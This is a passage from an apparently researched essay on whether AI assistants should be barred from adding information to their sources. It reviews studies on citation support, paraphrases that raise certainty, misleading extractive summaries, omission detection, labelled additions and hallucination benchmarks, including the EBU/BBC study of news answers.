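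The choice of checker alone can greatly change a result. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two checkers on the same 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, which summarises discussions on the site. A small trained checker flagged 28.8% as unsupported, and a general language model flagged 11.0%. Both flagged the same 8.7%, and at least one flagged 31.1%. The paper treats neither checker as authoritative, but presents the comparison between subjects as more reliable because both found the most unsupported claims in answers about finance.

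An AI system's answers can become more accurate while its citations get worse. Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, ran 4,326 searches based on a test of short factual questions in October 2025, and again in February 2026 after Google had changed the model behind AI Overviews. Search Engine Land reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. So the share of searches that gave a correct answer that the linked pages fully supported fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to 40% (0.91 × 0.44).

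Agnoli and colleagues also found no relation between support and accuracy when they graded the health overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. The researchers suggest that the model may have written its answers largely from training and found the citations afterwards, though they can't confirm this from their data.

#### Longer research reports

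Deep research systems search the web and write long reports with citations, usually by passing material between several AI agents. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's system to 94% for Claude with web search.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three leading open systems on 20 research tasks. They traced each failure back through the agents to find out where it began and whether it was a hallucination, meaning that the agent's own material did not support the sentence, or only a fault in the citations:

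| System | Citation recall | Share of errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% |

If each failed sentence contains one error, hallucinations affect about 13% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's reports, 8% in MS-Agent's and 88% in TrajectoryKit's. MS-Agent apparently makes fewer additions than AI-Q but has much lower recall, partly because its reports sometimes cite the agents' internal notes, which a reader cannot open. TrajectoryKit runs on a smaller model and often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

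Agents that handled one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages had errors in 0.9% of sentences, while AI-Q's summaries of all the pages found by a search had errors in 62.0%. Hirsch and colleagues then gave short extracts from the sources, instead of another agent's notes, to the agent that writes AI-Q's final report. On a larger set of 50 tasks, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The standard errors for recall are about four points, so the gain in recall could be due to chance.

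People don't always meet the standard either. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) examined a set of Wikipedia articles about people and reported that the text of the cited sources did not support 26.5% of the claims in the body of the articles. Some of these claims may be sound, because many articles cite books or paywalled pages that a checker cannot read. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat full support as normal in human writing.

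### Whether readers follow the links

Attribution protects readers only if some of them check. In a study by Ouyang and Narechania (2026), *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 12 students used nine AI systems to answer questions and judged whether the answers were accurate. They rarely looked at the references. They did so most often with ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were poor. The group was small, but people who haven't been asked to judge accuracy probably check less.

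Citations can raise people's trust in an answer even if they don't read them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants received chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the bad citations, or people who already had doubts may have been more inclined to check.

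Evidence from ordinary searching is less direct. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without increasing users' satisfaction. When people visit fewer websites, they are less likely to notice that a page and its summary disagree.

Links may still be useful to an editor, a lawyer or a program that has to check every statement. For everyone else, showing the supporting passage beside the statement should help, because they can check it at a glance instead of searching through a web page. With every system in Ouyang and Narechania's study, the students hovered more often than they clicked, which suggests that people will look at evidence if doing so takes very little effort.

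### What belongs to no single passage

Citations attach to statements, so they can miss information added by linking words such as "because". Suppose an answer reads "Ticket sales fell on Sunday because forecasters had warned of high winds", and cites the ferry report for the fall in sales and a weather forecast for the warning. Each source supports its half of the sentence, but neither supports the causal link, so the sentence fails the "according to" test. A checker that first splits the sentence into two claims may drop the "because" and approve both.

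Errors of this kind are common. STORM, an academic system that writes cited articles, reached about 85% recall and precision. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that most of STORM's remaining errors were inaccurate paraphrases and connections that were not in the sources, and few were invented sources.

Citations don't account for what an answer emphasizes. An answer about the ferry office could open with the strong weekend sales and mention the winds in passing, or do the reverse, and the links and scores would be identical. Leaving something out doesn't lower recall or precision either. When Agnoli and colleagues graded the health overviews for accuracy, missing content accounted for 89% of the points lost and stated errors for 11%.

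Some conclusions depend on a whole collection of sources. The evidence for "Most of the forty studies found no effect" is all forty studies, so a reader has to open every one to confirm it. "None of the reports mentions an injury" is even harder to attribute, because there is no passage to link to. A reader can check it only by reading all the reports, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

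## The case against the restriction

The arguments based on copying, checking and attribution all depend on the assumptions that an assistant can rewrite a text without changing what it says, and that readers are better off if it does. Both assumptions are open to challenge.

### Whether any rewrite keeps the meaning

Alpert (2026) rejects the first assumption in *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text*, a policy on AI writing for engineers at the company Clay. She writes that "every rewrite and rephrase changes the meaning of your writing". Authors choose their wording and structure partly to show which ideas matter most, but an editor who has only the finished text can't tell which choices were deliberate. The editor may replace one wording with another that looks equivalent and lose a distinction the author cared about. More is likely to be lost when the editor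 knows less about what the author was trying to communicate.

Suppose a ferry manager is answering complaints about cancelled crossings and writes, "On Monday high winds kept the boats in port." The manager puts the winds first because they are the excuse. An assistant changes this to "The boats stayed in port on Monday because of high winds", which opens with what customers are angry about. The facts are the same, but the manager would not have chosen that sentence.

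The essay reached more readers after Willison (2026) recommended it on his blog. It contains no measurements, and the truth of its broadest claim depends on what counts as meaning. If the meaning of a sentence is the set of cases it rules out, many rewrites preserve it, since "A and B" rules out the same cases as "B and A". If meaning includes emphasis and tone, almost any change of wording alters it. The point about the editor's knowledge holds under either definition, but it also applies to human copyeditors. An author can reduce the problem by telling the model what the text is for. Alpert herself accepts that heavier use of AI may make sense as the tools improve.

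All of this is consistent with the restriction, which forbids additions but permits losses. The new sentence loses the manager's emphasis but makes no new claim. This reply works only if a loss is never also an addition, and some deletions seem to be both.

### When deleting a word adds a claim

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "may" or "suggests", that marks a claim as uncertain. If an assistant shortens "High winds may have damaged the pier" to "High winds damaged the pier", every word of the result comes from the source. But by the standard of entailment, the deletion has added information, because the source allowed for the possibility that the winds did no damage and the new sentence rules it out. By the same standard, inserting "may" into a claim removes information, even though it makes the text longer.

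Removing the same words can also have opposite effects in different sentences:

| Source | After the deletion | Does the source entail it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some ferries to Calais were late. | Some ferries were late. | yes |
| All ferries to Calais were late. | All ferries were late. | no |
| High winds may have damaged the pier. | High winds damaged the pier. | no |

Deleting words can add information. Dropping "to Calais" from "all ferries to Calais" extends a claim about one route to every route, and dropping a hedge also breaks the restriction. Checking whether the original text entails the new one distinguishes lost information from added information, which counting words can't do.

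Models often change hedges. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, describe a radiology report in which chronic lung disease was one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. A small model, Qwen3 8B, stated in its paraphrase that the disease was the cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the wrong condition.

The researchers had five models rewrite 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from radiology reports, one sentence at a time. Another model then compared each rewrite with its original and judged which expressed more certainty.

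| Task | Rewrites that changed the certainty, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5–64.0% |
| Rewrite it as a newspaper would report it | 44.3–75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3–38.3% |
| Simplify it for a patient | 12.5–26.8% |

Only increases in certainty count as additions, and on average 26.7% of the scientific paraphrases sounded more certain than the source. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original degree of certainty, the figure was still 19.4%. Larger models also raised certainty, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 31.7% of the findings it rewrote as news.

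Many of these changes must be slight, because people agreed only weakly when judging the same pairs. But the judging model matched the average human verdict better than a typical individual did. The researchers also tested whether models strengthen claims they already believe, and found no meaningful correlation.

A summary can widen the scope of a claim in much the same way. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. They looked for three changes: a result about particular patients that became a general statement, a past-tense result that moved into the present tense, and a description that became a recommendation. "Patients in the trial improved" might turn into "The treatment is effective", for example. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 drew a broad conclusion of this kind themselves.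 The summaries drew one more often:

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| DeepSeek | 46 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

Asking for accuracy made two of these three models worse. All three are now old, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a general instruction to be careful. Wording matters to readers, since participants in the experiment reported in *Generics in science communication* (2026) took unhedged general statements to apply more widely than claims that used "might" or the past tense.

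### True statements with false suggestions

Readers also infer things that a text does not assert, so an output can satisfy the restriction and still mislead them. Suppose a harbour log records that all the boats returned safely after a storm, and an assistant writes "Some of the boats returned safely." The log entails this sentence, but anyone with a relative at sea would be alarmed, because it suggests that other boats did not return safely.

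Linguists call the inference from "some" to "not all" a scalar implicature. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when a speaker uses the weaker of two related words, the listener concludes that the stronger one does not apply. People draw this conclusion very reliably. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026), human participants recognised the "not all" behind "some" every time. The model Gemma 3 27B did too, but two other models gave the right answers even without seeing the sentences, so a perfect score on this test may be weak evidence of understanding.

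An entailment checker should approve replacing "all" with "some", even though "some" can suggest "not all", because a writer can add "in fact, all of them" without contradiction. A checker that reasons at length may be especially literal, since thinking makes reasoning models read "some" and "or" literally, according to *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026). Banning weaker words would be impractical because condensing a text often requires less specific language, and how strongly a weaker word suggests that the stronger one is false varies from pair to pair.

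The order of sentences can suggest things too, which is awkward for a restriction that explicitly permits reordering. Compare these two texts:

> The company cut its safety staff. A ferry ran aground.

> A ferry ran aground. The company cut its safety staff.

The first text suggests that the cuts led to the accident. The second suggests that the company blamed its safety staff for the accident and dismissed some of them. Neither text states a cause, and the two are logically equivalent, so a checker that examines one claim at a time would find no difference between them.

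Even copying sentences in their original order is not safe. Here is a short source:

> The harbour master closed the berth on Friday. The captain ignored the order. He was fined £500.

If an assistant leaves out the middle sentence, "he" refers to the harbour master, so the official who closed the berth appears to have paid the fine. If it copies only the last sentence, the reader can't tell who "he" is.

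### How often copied summaries mislead

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, counted such problems in summaries made entirely of copied text. They took 100 news articles and had 16 systems summarise each one by extraction, which gave 1,600 summaries. Two annotators read every summary against its article. They found at least one of five problems in 30.3% of them:

| Problem | What happens | Share of summaries |
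|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "he" or "that" points to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word points to nothing, or could point to several things | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | A passage connects falsely with its new neighbour | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | A linking word such as "but" has lost the statement it responds to | 10.7% |
| Other misleading information | The selection leaves a wrong impression | 4.9% |

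One article reported that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest but leave their rubbish behind. It introduced an Indian army team's plan to climb up and collect the rubbish with "That's why". One system copied the sentence about failed climbs, left out the mention of rubbish and went straight to "That's why", so the army seemed to be responding to the failures. Another system, which copied parts of sentences, put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although they had died trying to climb the mountain.

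Only the two "incorrect" categories break the restriction, because in those cases the article does not entail the summary. Together they affect at most 5.0% of the summaries. The paper cites earlier studies of rewritten summaries of articles from the same collection, and one found that about 30% of the summaries were not entailed by their source. Copying therefore seems to prevent most additions, but many of the copied summaries are still confusing or misleading in other ways. The systems predate current language models. They also all kept passages in their original order, so the study did not test the effects of reordering.

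Copying the first three sentences of the article caused the fewest problems, since neighbouring sentences usually supply each other's context. Another remedy is to replace a stray pronoun with the noun it stood for, and a simple program that did this repaired 16 of 28 incorrect references. Changing "he" to "the captain" adds nothing to the source, but a strict copying rule forbids it, so the loosest form of the restriction is safer in this respect than the strictest.

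### Coverage as a second requirement

Omissions can mislead more seriously than pronouns. A summary of a drug trial may report that the drug reduced deaths but leave out that it doubled the number of strokes. Everything in the summary is faithful to the trial, but a patient could still make a bad decision by relying on it.

Such omissions are common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 unsupported statements. *Gavel* (2026) reports that models summarizing legal cases left out more key information as the cases got longer, while the accuracy of what they included often stayed the same or improved.

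The natural reply is to require coverage as well. The source would still have to entail the output, but the output would also have to entail the important facts in the source. These two requirements would rule out the trial summary, because it doesn't mention the strokes, and "Some of the boats returned safely", because "some" does not entail "all". They would not help with the two sentences about the grounded ferry, which give the same facts in different orders.

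#### Finding what is missing

A missing fact leaves nothing in the output for a checker to examine. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how much this matters, using notes of medical consultations. They paired each flawed note with a correct version and recorded how often a language model judge gave the flawed note the lower score. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, eight versions of the judge achieved 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered material, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Different wording and repeated votes did not solve the problem.

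Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the consultation and look for each one in the note. This worked better than asking whether anything was missing. One version of the method caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the complete ones, so it still missed most of the flawed notes.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, look for omissions by changing the source. Their method replaces one fact with a plausible alternative, keeps the summary as it is, and measures how much less probable the summary becomes. If ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens, the drop is

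Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source).

A summary that states the fact should become much less probable, while one that omits it should hardly change. With invented figures, changing 1,200 to 1,500 in the ferry report might have these effects:

| Summary | ℓ with the original | ℓ with the altered source | Drop, Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office sold 1,200 tickets on Saturday. | −0.40 | −1.10 | 0.70 |
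| The office sold many tickets on Saturday. | −1.00 | −1.05 | 0.05 |

The small drop in the second row suggests that the summary omits the number. COVERAGE-TRACE averages the drop over up to three alternatives, so one odd replacement matters less.

The researchers tested it on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary stated a fact and the other omitted it. They measured the probability that the method would rank a summary with an omission above one without, where guessing would again score 0.5. This probability was between 0.764 and 0.825 across four open models, while the best other method they tried reached 0.640.

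However, much of this advantage may come from wording. In one case, replacing "simple" with "complex" in the source distinguished the two summaries correctly, but replacing it with the synonym "straightforward" also changed the scores and reversed their order. When the researchers used a single alternative and subtracted the effect of such harmless rewording, the results fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. An assistant that paraphrases well would therefore be hard to check this way. Someone also has to specify which fact to look for.

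#### Deciding what matters

A summary that had to include every fact would reproduce the source. Lin and colleagues compared 2.9 million sentences from hospital notes with clinicians' summaries of the same stays. The summaries directly stated the content of only 5.9% of the sentences and indirectly reflected another 30.5%. Someone has to decide which facts to include, and different models' judgments do not match without guidance. When two models graded the importance of the same details in Fox and colleagues' study, agreement between their grades was barely better than chance (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect). For a different pair of models given written criteria, agreement was 0.66.

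Lin and colleagues' system, OmitEHR, is trained on past summaries to rank the sentences in a new patient's notes by how likely a clinician would be to include them. A language model then checks whether the AI's summary covers the top 100. In a blind review of 25 hospital stays, OmitEHR listed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians confirmed, compared with 3.3 for a system that used a language model to judge importance. But clinicians leave things out too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found a material discrepancy in every one, so a system trained on such notes may learn to leave out some of the same things.

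#### What coverage costs in length

Covering more facts takes more words. If a report contains 40 important facts and each takes 12 words to state, covering them all takes 480 words, and a 150-word limit leaves room for only 12 of them. In Ive and colleagues' test of hospital guidelines, the more complete answers were much longer. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) found, by adjusting the parts of a model that control length, that longer summaries were more informative but less concise, and that some of the extra text was redundant.

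A higher word limit doesn't guarantee better coverage, since a model can use the extra words for minor details. *Gavel* found that length explained only a small part of the differences in quality once it accounted for model family. One way to keep an answer short is to list its omissions elsewhere. *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface for questions about research papers, shows relevant claims from the paper beside the answer and puts those the answer left out under a separate heading. The reader can then see what is missing without reading the whole paper.

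### Additions that readers need

A faithful and complete text may still be useless to someone who does not understand it. Srikanth and Li (2020), in *Elaborative Simplification*, studied news articles that professional editors had rewritten for children. One original article mentions that some Egyptian mummies still have arteries and that scientists can sometimes tell whether these had hardened. The children's version adds "An artery is a tube that moves blood through the body." The restriction would forbid that sentence, though many young readers would need it to understand the passage.

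Srikanth and Li confirmed 1,299 such additions in 1,042 simplified articles, and their method probably missed others. Some were definitions that would fit any article on the subject, but others drew conclusions about the particular story. For example, an article about a girl who attends two schools each year gained the sentence "Switching between schools makes it more difficult to learn." *Elaborative Simplification as Implicit Questions Under Discussion* (Wu, Sheffield and colleagues, 2023) treats additions like these as answers to questions readers would otherwise have, such as what an artery is.

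Medical writers add even more. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) compared 200 plain-language summaries of medical reviews with the reviews' technical abstracts. Annotators classed 1,213 of the 2,740 sentences (44%) as explanations that went beyond the abstract, and found no matching sentence in the abstract for 796 of these. They labelled 512 of the explanations as describing methods or results, which the writers could have taken from the full review. Some of these would no longer be additions if the assistant received the whole review, but the definitions and much of the background would probably still be missing from it.

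True additions can also help adults who are reading ordinary news. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of an article that refers only to "Mr Juncker". The summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which was correct and told readers why his opinion mattered. The researchers checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries by BART, an early summarisation model:

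| Item in the summary | Share |
|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 67.7% |
| Absent from the article but true | 15.5% |
| Absent from the article, and false or impossible to confirm | 14.8% |
| Taken from the article but misused | 1.9% |

A ban on additions would have removed slightly more true items than bad ones. The same figures also support the ban, because an item that was not in the article had only about an even chance of being true. Current models contain more knowledge than BART did, but additions remain a risk where explanation is most useful, as in Williams's clinical trial summaries for patients.

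The restriction also prevents an assistant from correcting its source. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries for testing hallucination checkers, gives the example of a passage stating that "water has a smell". A summary that describes water as odourless is true but counts as a hallucination. The consequences are worse if a leaflet mistakenly lists a 50 mg dose as 500 mg. An assistant under the restriction has to repeat the dangerous figure, even if the model could easily recognise the error.

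Useful deductions are less of a problem, because the loosest form of the restriction already permits them.

### Showing additions separately

An assistant could be free to add information as long as it keeps the additions apart from the rest. For the leaflet, it might write:

Suppose a medicine's leaflet says to take one 500 mg tablet a day, but the usual dose is 50 mg. An assistant that may not add information can repeat or rephrase the leaflet's instruction but can't warn the reader about the dose. Without the restriction, it could give the usual dose, note that this is not in the leaflet, and suggest asking a pharmacist before taking the tablet.

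Flagging a possible error in the leaflet is better than repeating it or silently correcting it, because the reader learns that the leaflet may be wrong and can ask someone. It also replaces the ban on additions with a duty to label them. Alpert's policy similarly lets engineers quote otherwise prohibited AI text if they mark it clearly.

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) presents InkSync, a working editor that shows each change a language model suggests inside the document, where the author can accept or dismiss it. If a change would introduce new information, InkSync displays a warning and offers search queries for checking it. It also records all the text that came from the model, so that another person can audit the document later.

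The researchers' first study showed why this was needed. People used several versions of the editor to improve and personalise emails, and of the 200 finished documents, 28% contained minor factual errors and 12% contained major ones. In a second study, writers accepted 44% fewer inaccurate edits when they had the option to verify new information. A later audit could catch as many as 73% of inaccurate edits. The studies used sales emails and an early generation of models, but the approach seems sensible for other documents, because writers can accept a corrected comma at a glance and save their attention for new facts.

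Labelling also allows a different check for each kind of sentence. You and Guo's PlainQAFact classifies each sentence of a medical summary as a simplification or an explanation. It checks simplifications against the abstract alone, and explanations against the abstract plus medical textbooks and reference articles. A definition can then pass because a textbook supports it, while claims about what the study found must still match the abstract.

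Some additions are hard to separate from the original text. A definition can go in a box or a footnote, but the title and first name added in "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" belong inside the sentence. Square brackets could mark them, as they already mark editors' insertions in quotations. Brackets could not mark a dropped "may", because there are no words to enclose, or a reordering that suggests a new cause. An assistant would have to avoid those changes or show the original beside the rewrite.

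The labels can also be wrong. In InkSync, the model that proposes an edit also labels whether it contains new information. If the model adds a fact without labelling it, the author sees what looks like an ordinary change of wording, and may trust it more because other edits carry warnings. A separate entailment check on every unlabelled edit would reduce this risk, but would again rely on a fallible checker.

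## How often AI summaries contain additions

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in most of the one-sentence news summaries that models wrote at the time. Additions are now uncommon in any single sentence, but a long summary still has a fair chance of containing one. In a large test from late 2025, a checker flagged about one in thirty summaries from the most faithful model and more than one in ten from several better-known models.

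### Tests that supply the document

Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, has ranked models by how often their summaries add information that isn't in the source. Its original test used 1,000 articles. The leading models' scores eventually became too close to tell apart, so Vectara switched to a harder test of more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport. The articles run to as many as 32,000 tokens, and about half are difficult. One is a manual explaining how a chip's pins determine the way it starts up.

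Each model receives an article and instructions to summarise it "using only the information in the given passage". The model must not infer anything or use its own knowledge, and the summary must not exceed a fifth of the article's length. Vectara's own checker, HHEM, then scores each summary between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the published rate is the share of summaries that do.

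Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%, and Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%. These four are more capable and can reason at length before they answer. Vectara doesn't explain why they did worse, but long reasoning may lead a model to draw conclusions that the instructions forbid. Vectara sells a tool for correcting hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in a test that finds many of them.

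A related ranking uses a different judge, FaithJudge, a language model prompted with examples of summaries in which people have marked errors. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024.

Google's test, FACTS Grounding, covers more kinds of work. It consists of 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document (Google DeepMind, 2024). The requests are for summaries, rewritten documents and long answers to questions, in fields such as finance, medicine and law. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which has the same requests but newer judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each read the whole answer and fail it if it contains a single unsupported claim. The score is the average of the two judges'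 pass rates.

Among fifteen models, scores ranged from 29.3% for o4-mini to 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the ranking with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), so even the leading model failed on almost a quarter of the requests.

An answer also fails if it is too vague to be useful, so some of those failures are not additions. In one example, a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a detailed report, and the model replies that wind energy is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". This is faithful to the report but leaves out nearly everything the user wanted. The judges are also stricter than people. On 320 answers rated by both, people rejected about a fifth, while the paper's figures imply that the two judges rejected 30% on average.

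Several models appear in more than one of these tests:

| Model | Vectara: summaries flagged | FaithJudge: outputs flagged | FACTS Grounding: answers failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | – | 31.0% |
| GPT-5 | over 10% | – | 30.4% |
| Grok 4 | over 10% | – | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 6.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 6.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 11.9% | 54.4% |

The three models with results on both FaithJudge and FACTS failed about four to five times as often on FACTS. A hallucination rate such as 6% therefore means little without the name of the test.

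Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS Grounding, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, down from 69.6% for GPT-5. These declines probably came from how developers trained each model, rather than from the newer models knowing more. Gemini 3 Pro did answer more questions correctly from memory than Gemini 2.5 Pro (76.4% compared with 63.2%), but across all fifteen models, those that knew more tended to do slightly better on FACTS Grounding. Companies have since released stronger models than any of these, but the two declines are a reason not to assume that every new model adds less than the one before.

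### Why the rates differ

#### Counting sentences or whole summaries

The rate of additions in the same text looks much lower per sentence than per summary. Suppose a model adds something in 1% of its sentences, and additions occur independently across sentences. A 20-sentence summary then has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of containing no additions, and about an 18% chance of containing at least one.

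For a rate p per sentence and a summary of n sentences, the chance of at least one addition is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. It grows quickly with length:

| Rate per sentence | 5 sentences | 20 sentences | 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 6% | 26% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 3% | 14% | 46% | 95% |

A rate of 1% is realistic for an easy task, since Hirsch and colleagues found a rate of 0.9% in one system's summaries of single web pages.

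Additions probably cluster, since one misinterpretation of a document may lead to several related mistakes. At 1% per sentence, 20-sentence summaries contain an average of 0.2 additions each. If every affected summary had four additions, only 5% of summaries would be affected. If no summary had more than one, 20% would be affected, so the figure of 18% is close to the worst case. Clustering doesn't change the total number of additions, so someone who reads five such summaries a day will still encounter an average of one addition a day.

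#### Longer and harder documents

Vectara found higher rates for longer articles and for more difficult ones. The rates for longer articles may be higher partly because their summaries can be longer. A summary can be up to a fifth as long as its article, so a 500-word article allows 100 words and a 10,000-word article allows 2,000. A model with the same rate per sentence on both would fail more often on the long article because it writes more. Models may also be less accurate when they have more text to keep track of, as Augenstein's review suggests. Comparing summaries of equal length would help separate the two effects.

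Difficulty matters for a more direct reason. A loose paraphrase of a personal story about panic attacks, one of Vectara's easy articles, can still be correct, but a summary of the chip manual that confuses two groups of pins changes the meaning.

#### Background knowledge and inference

The tests also differ in what they allow a model to add. In FACTS Grounding, an answer can pass if each claim is supported by the prompt or does "not require grounding", so the judges have to decide whether a sentence such as "Calais is in France" needs support.

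Vectara's instructions forbid both outside knowledge and inference. A model that adds the ferry office's 1,200 and 900 tickets to get 2,100 violates them, even though the total follows from the source. In this respect, the instructions are stricter than the loosest form of the restriction. But the checker does not test for inference separately, so it may well accept the total.

Counting harmless background as an addition can change which writer looks more faithful, as it did with the human-written summaries of science news that Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues studied.

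#### Refusals and vague answers

Vectara leaves refusals out of its rate, while FACTS Grounding treats evasive answers as failures. Suppose a model would add something to 10 of 100 summaries but refuses to write 5 of those 10. Vectara's method then gives it a rate of 5/95, or 5.3%, instead of 10%. Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarised so that readers can spot this. Its list of the 25 best models includes only those that summarised at least 95%, a threshold the model in this example would just meet.

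The judges account for some of the remaining differences. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) acknowledges that both specialised checkers and general language models still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately.

### Assistants answering questions about the news

In ordinary use, an assistant often has to find its own sources, and it has no instruction against adding to them. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC studied this situation in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audiences, and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reports where possible. Journalists judged 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

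They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. This figure combines several kinds of error, and many of them are not additions:

| Problem | Answers with a significant problem | Relation to additions |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | Includes claims that the cited source doesn't support, but also missing sources and misleading references |
| Accuracy | 20% | Includes invented details, but also facts that were out of date |
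| Context | 14% | Mostly omissions |
| Direct quotations | 12% of answers that contained one | Mostly invented or altered words, and some wrong speakers |

Much of the sourcing figure comes from Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would be about 18%. The assistants differed much less in accuracy, and all four had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers.

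The accuracy figure can't serve as a rate of additions because it also counts errors caused by a poor choice of source. Copilot's answer to a question about bird flu described a vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, but the BBC article it cited was from 2006, which made the answer nearly twenty years out of date. Gemini's answer about American tariffs cited a suitable source but changed its meaning. The answer stated that the tariffs applied to goods "including fentanyl-related items", while the cited White House document describes them as a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.

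Additions are easier to measure in quotations, because a reader can compare a quotation with its source word for word. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. The figure was 4% for Copilot and 20% for Gemini. When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, two of the quotations in its answer appeared to be invented. A third changed a union leader's phrase "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. The new wording might have been acceptable as a paraphrase, but the quotation marks made it a false claim about what she said. Software that checked for exact matches with the source would have caught all three.

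The assistants also rarely declined to answer, refusing only 17 of a wider set of 3,113 questions. A BBC journalist who reviewed one of Gemini's answers observed that a good reporter would have explained the limits of what was known, while the assistant tried to fill the gap. Under the restriction, an assistant has to say when its sources don't contain the answer.

Some questions were much harder than others. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants had particular trouble with fast-moving events. For example, when asked who the pope was, Copilot named Francis and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

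The BBC had run a similar study six months earlier, so the results can be roughly compared. Among answers that the BBC itself judged, the share with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%, but this change could be due to chance, given 362 answers in the earlier round and 237 in the later one. The BBC had mostly used paid versions in the earlier round, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

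These results deserve some caution because the journalists were judging how assistants handled their own employers' work, and broadcasters compete with assistants for the public's attention. Asking for one broadcaster's reports may also have led assistants to cite that broadcaster for information found elsewhere. Neither problem explains the invented quotations.

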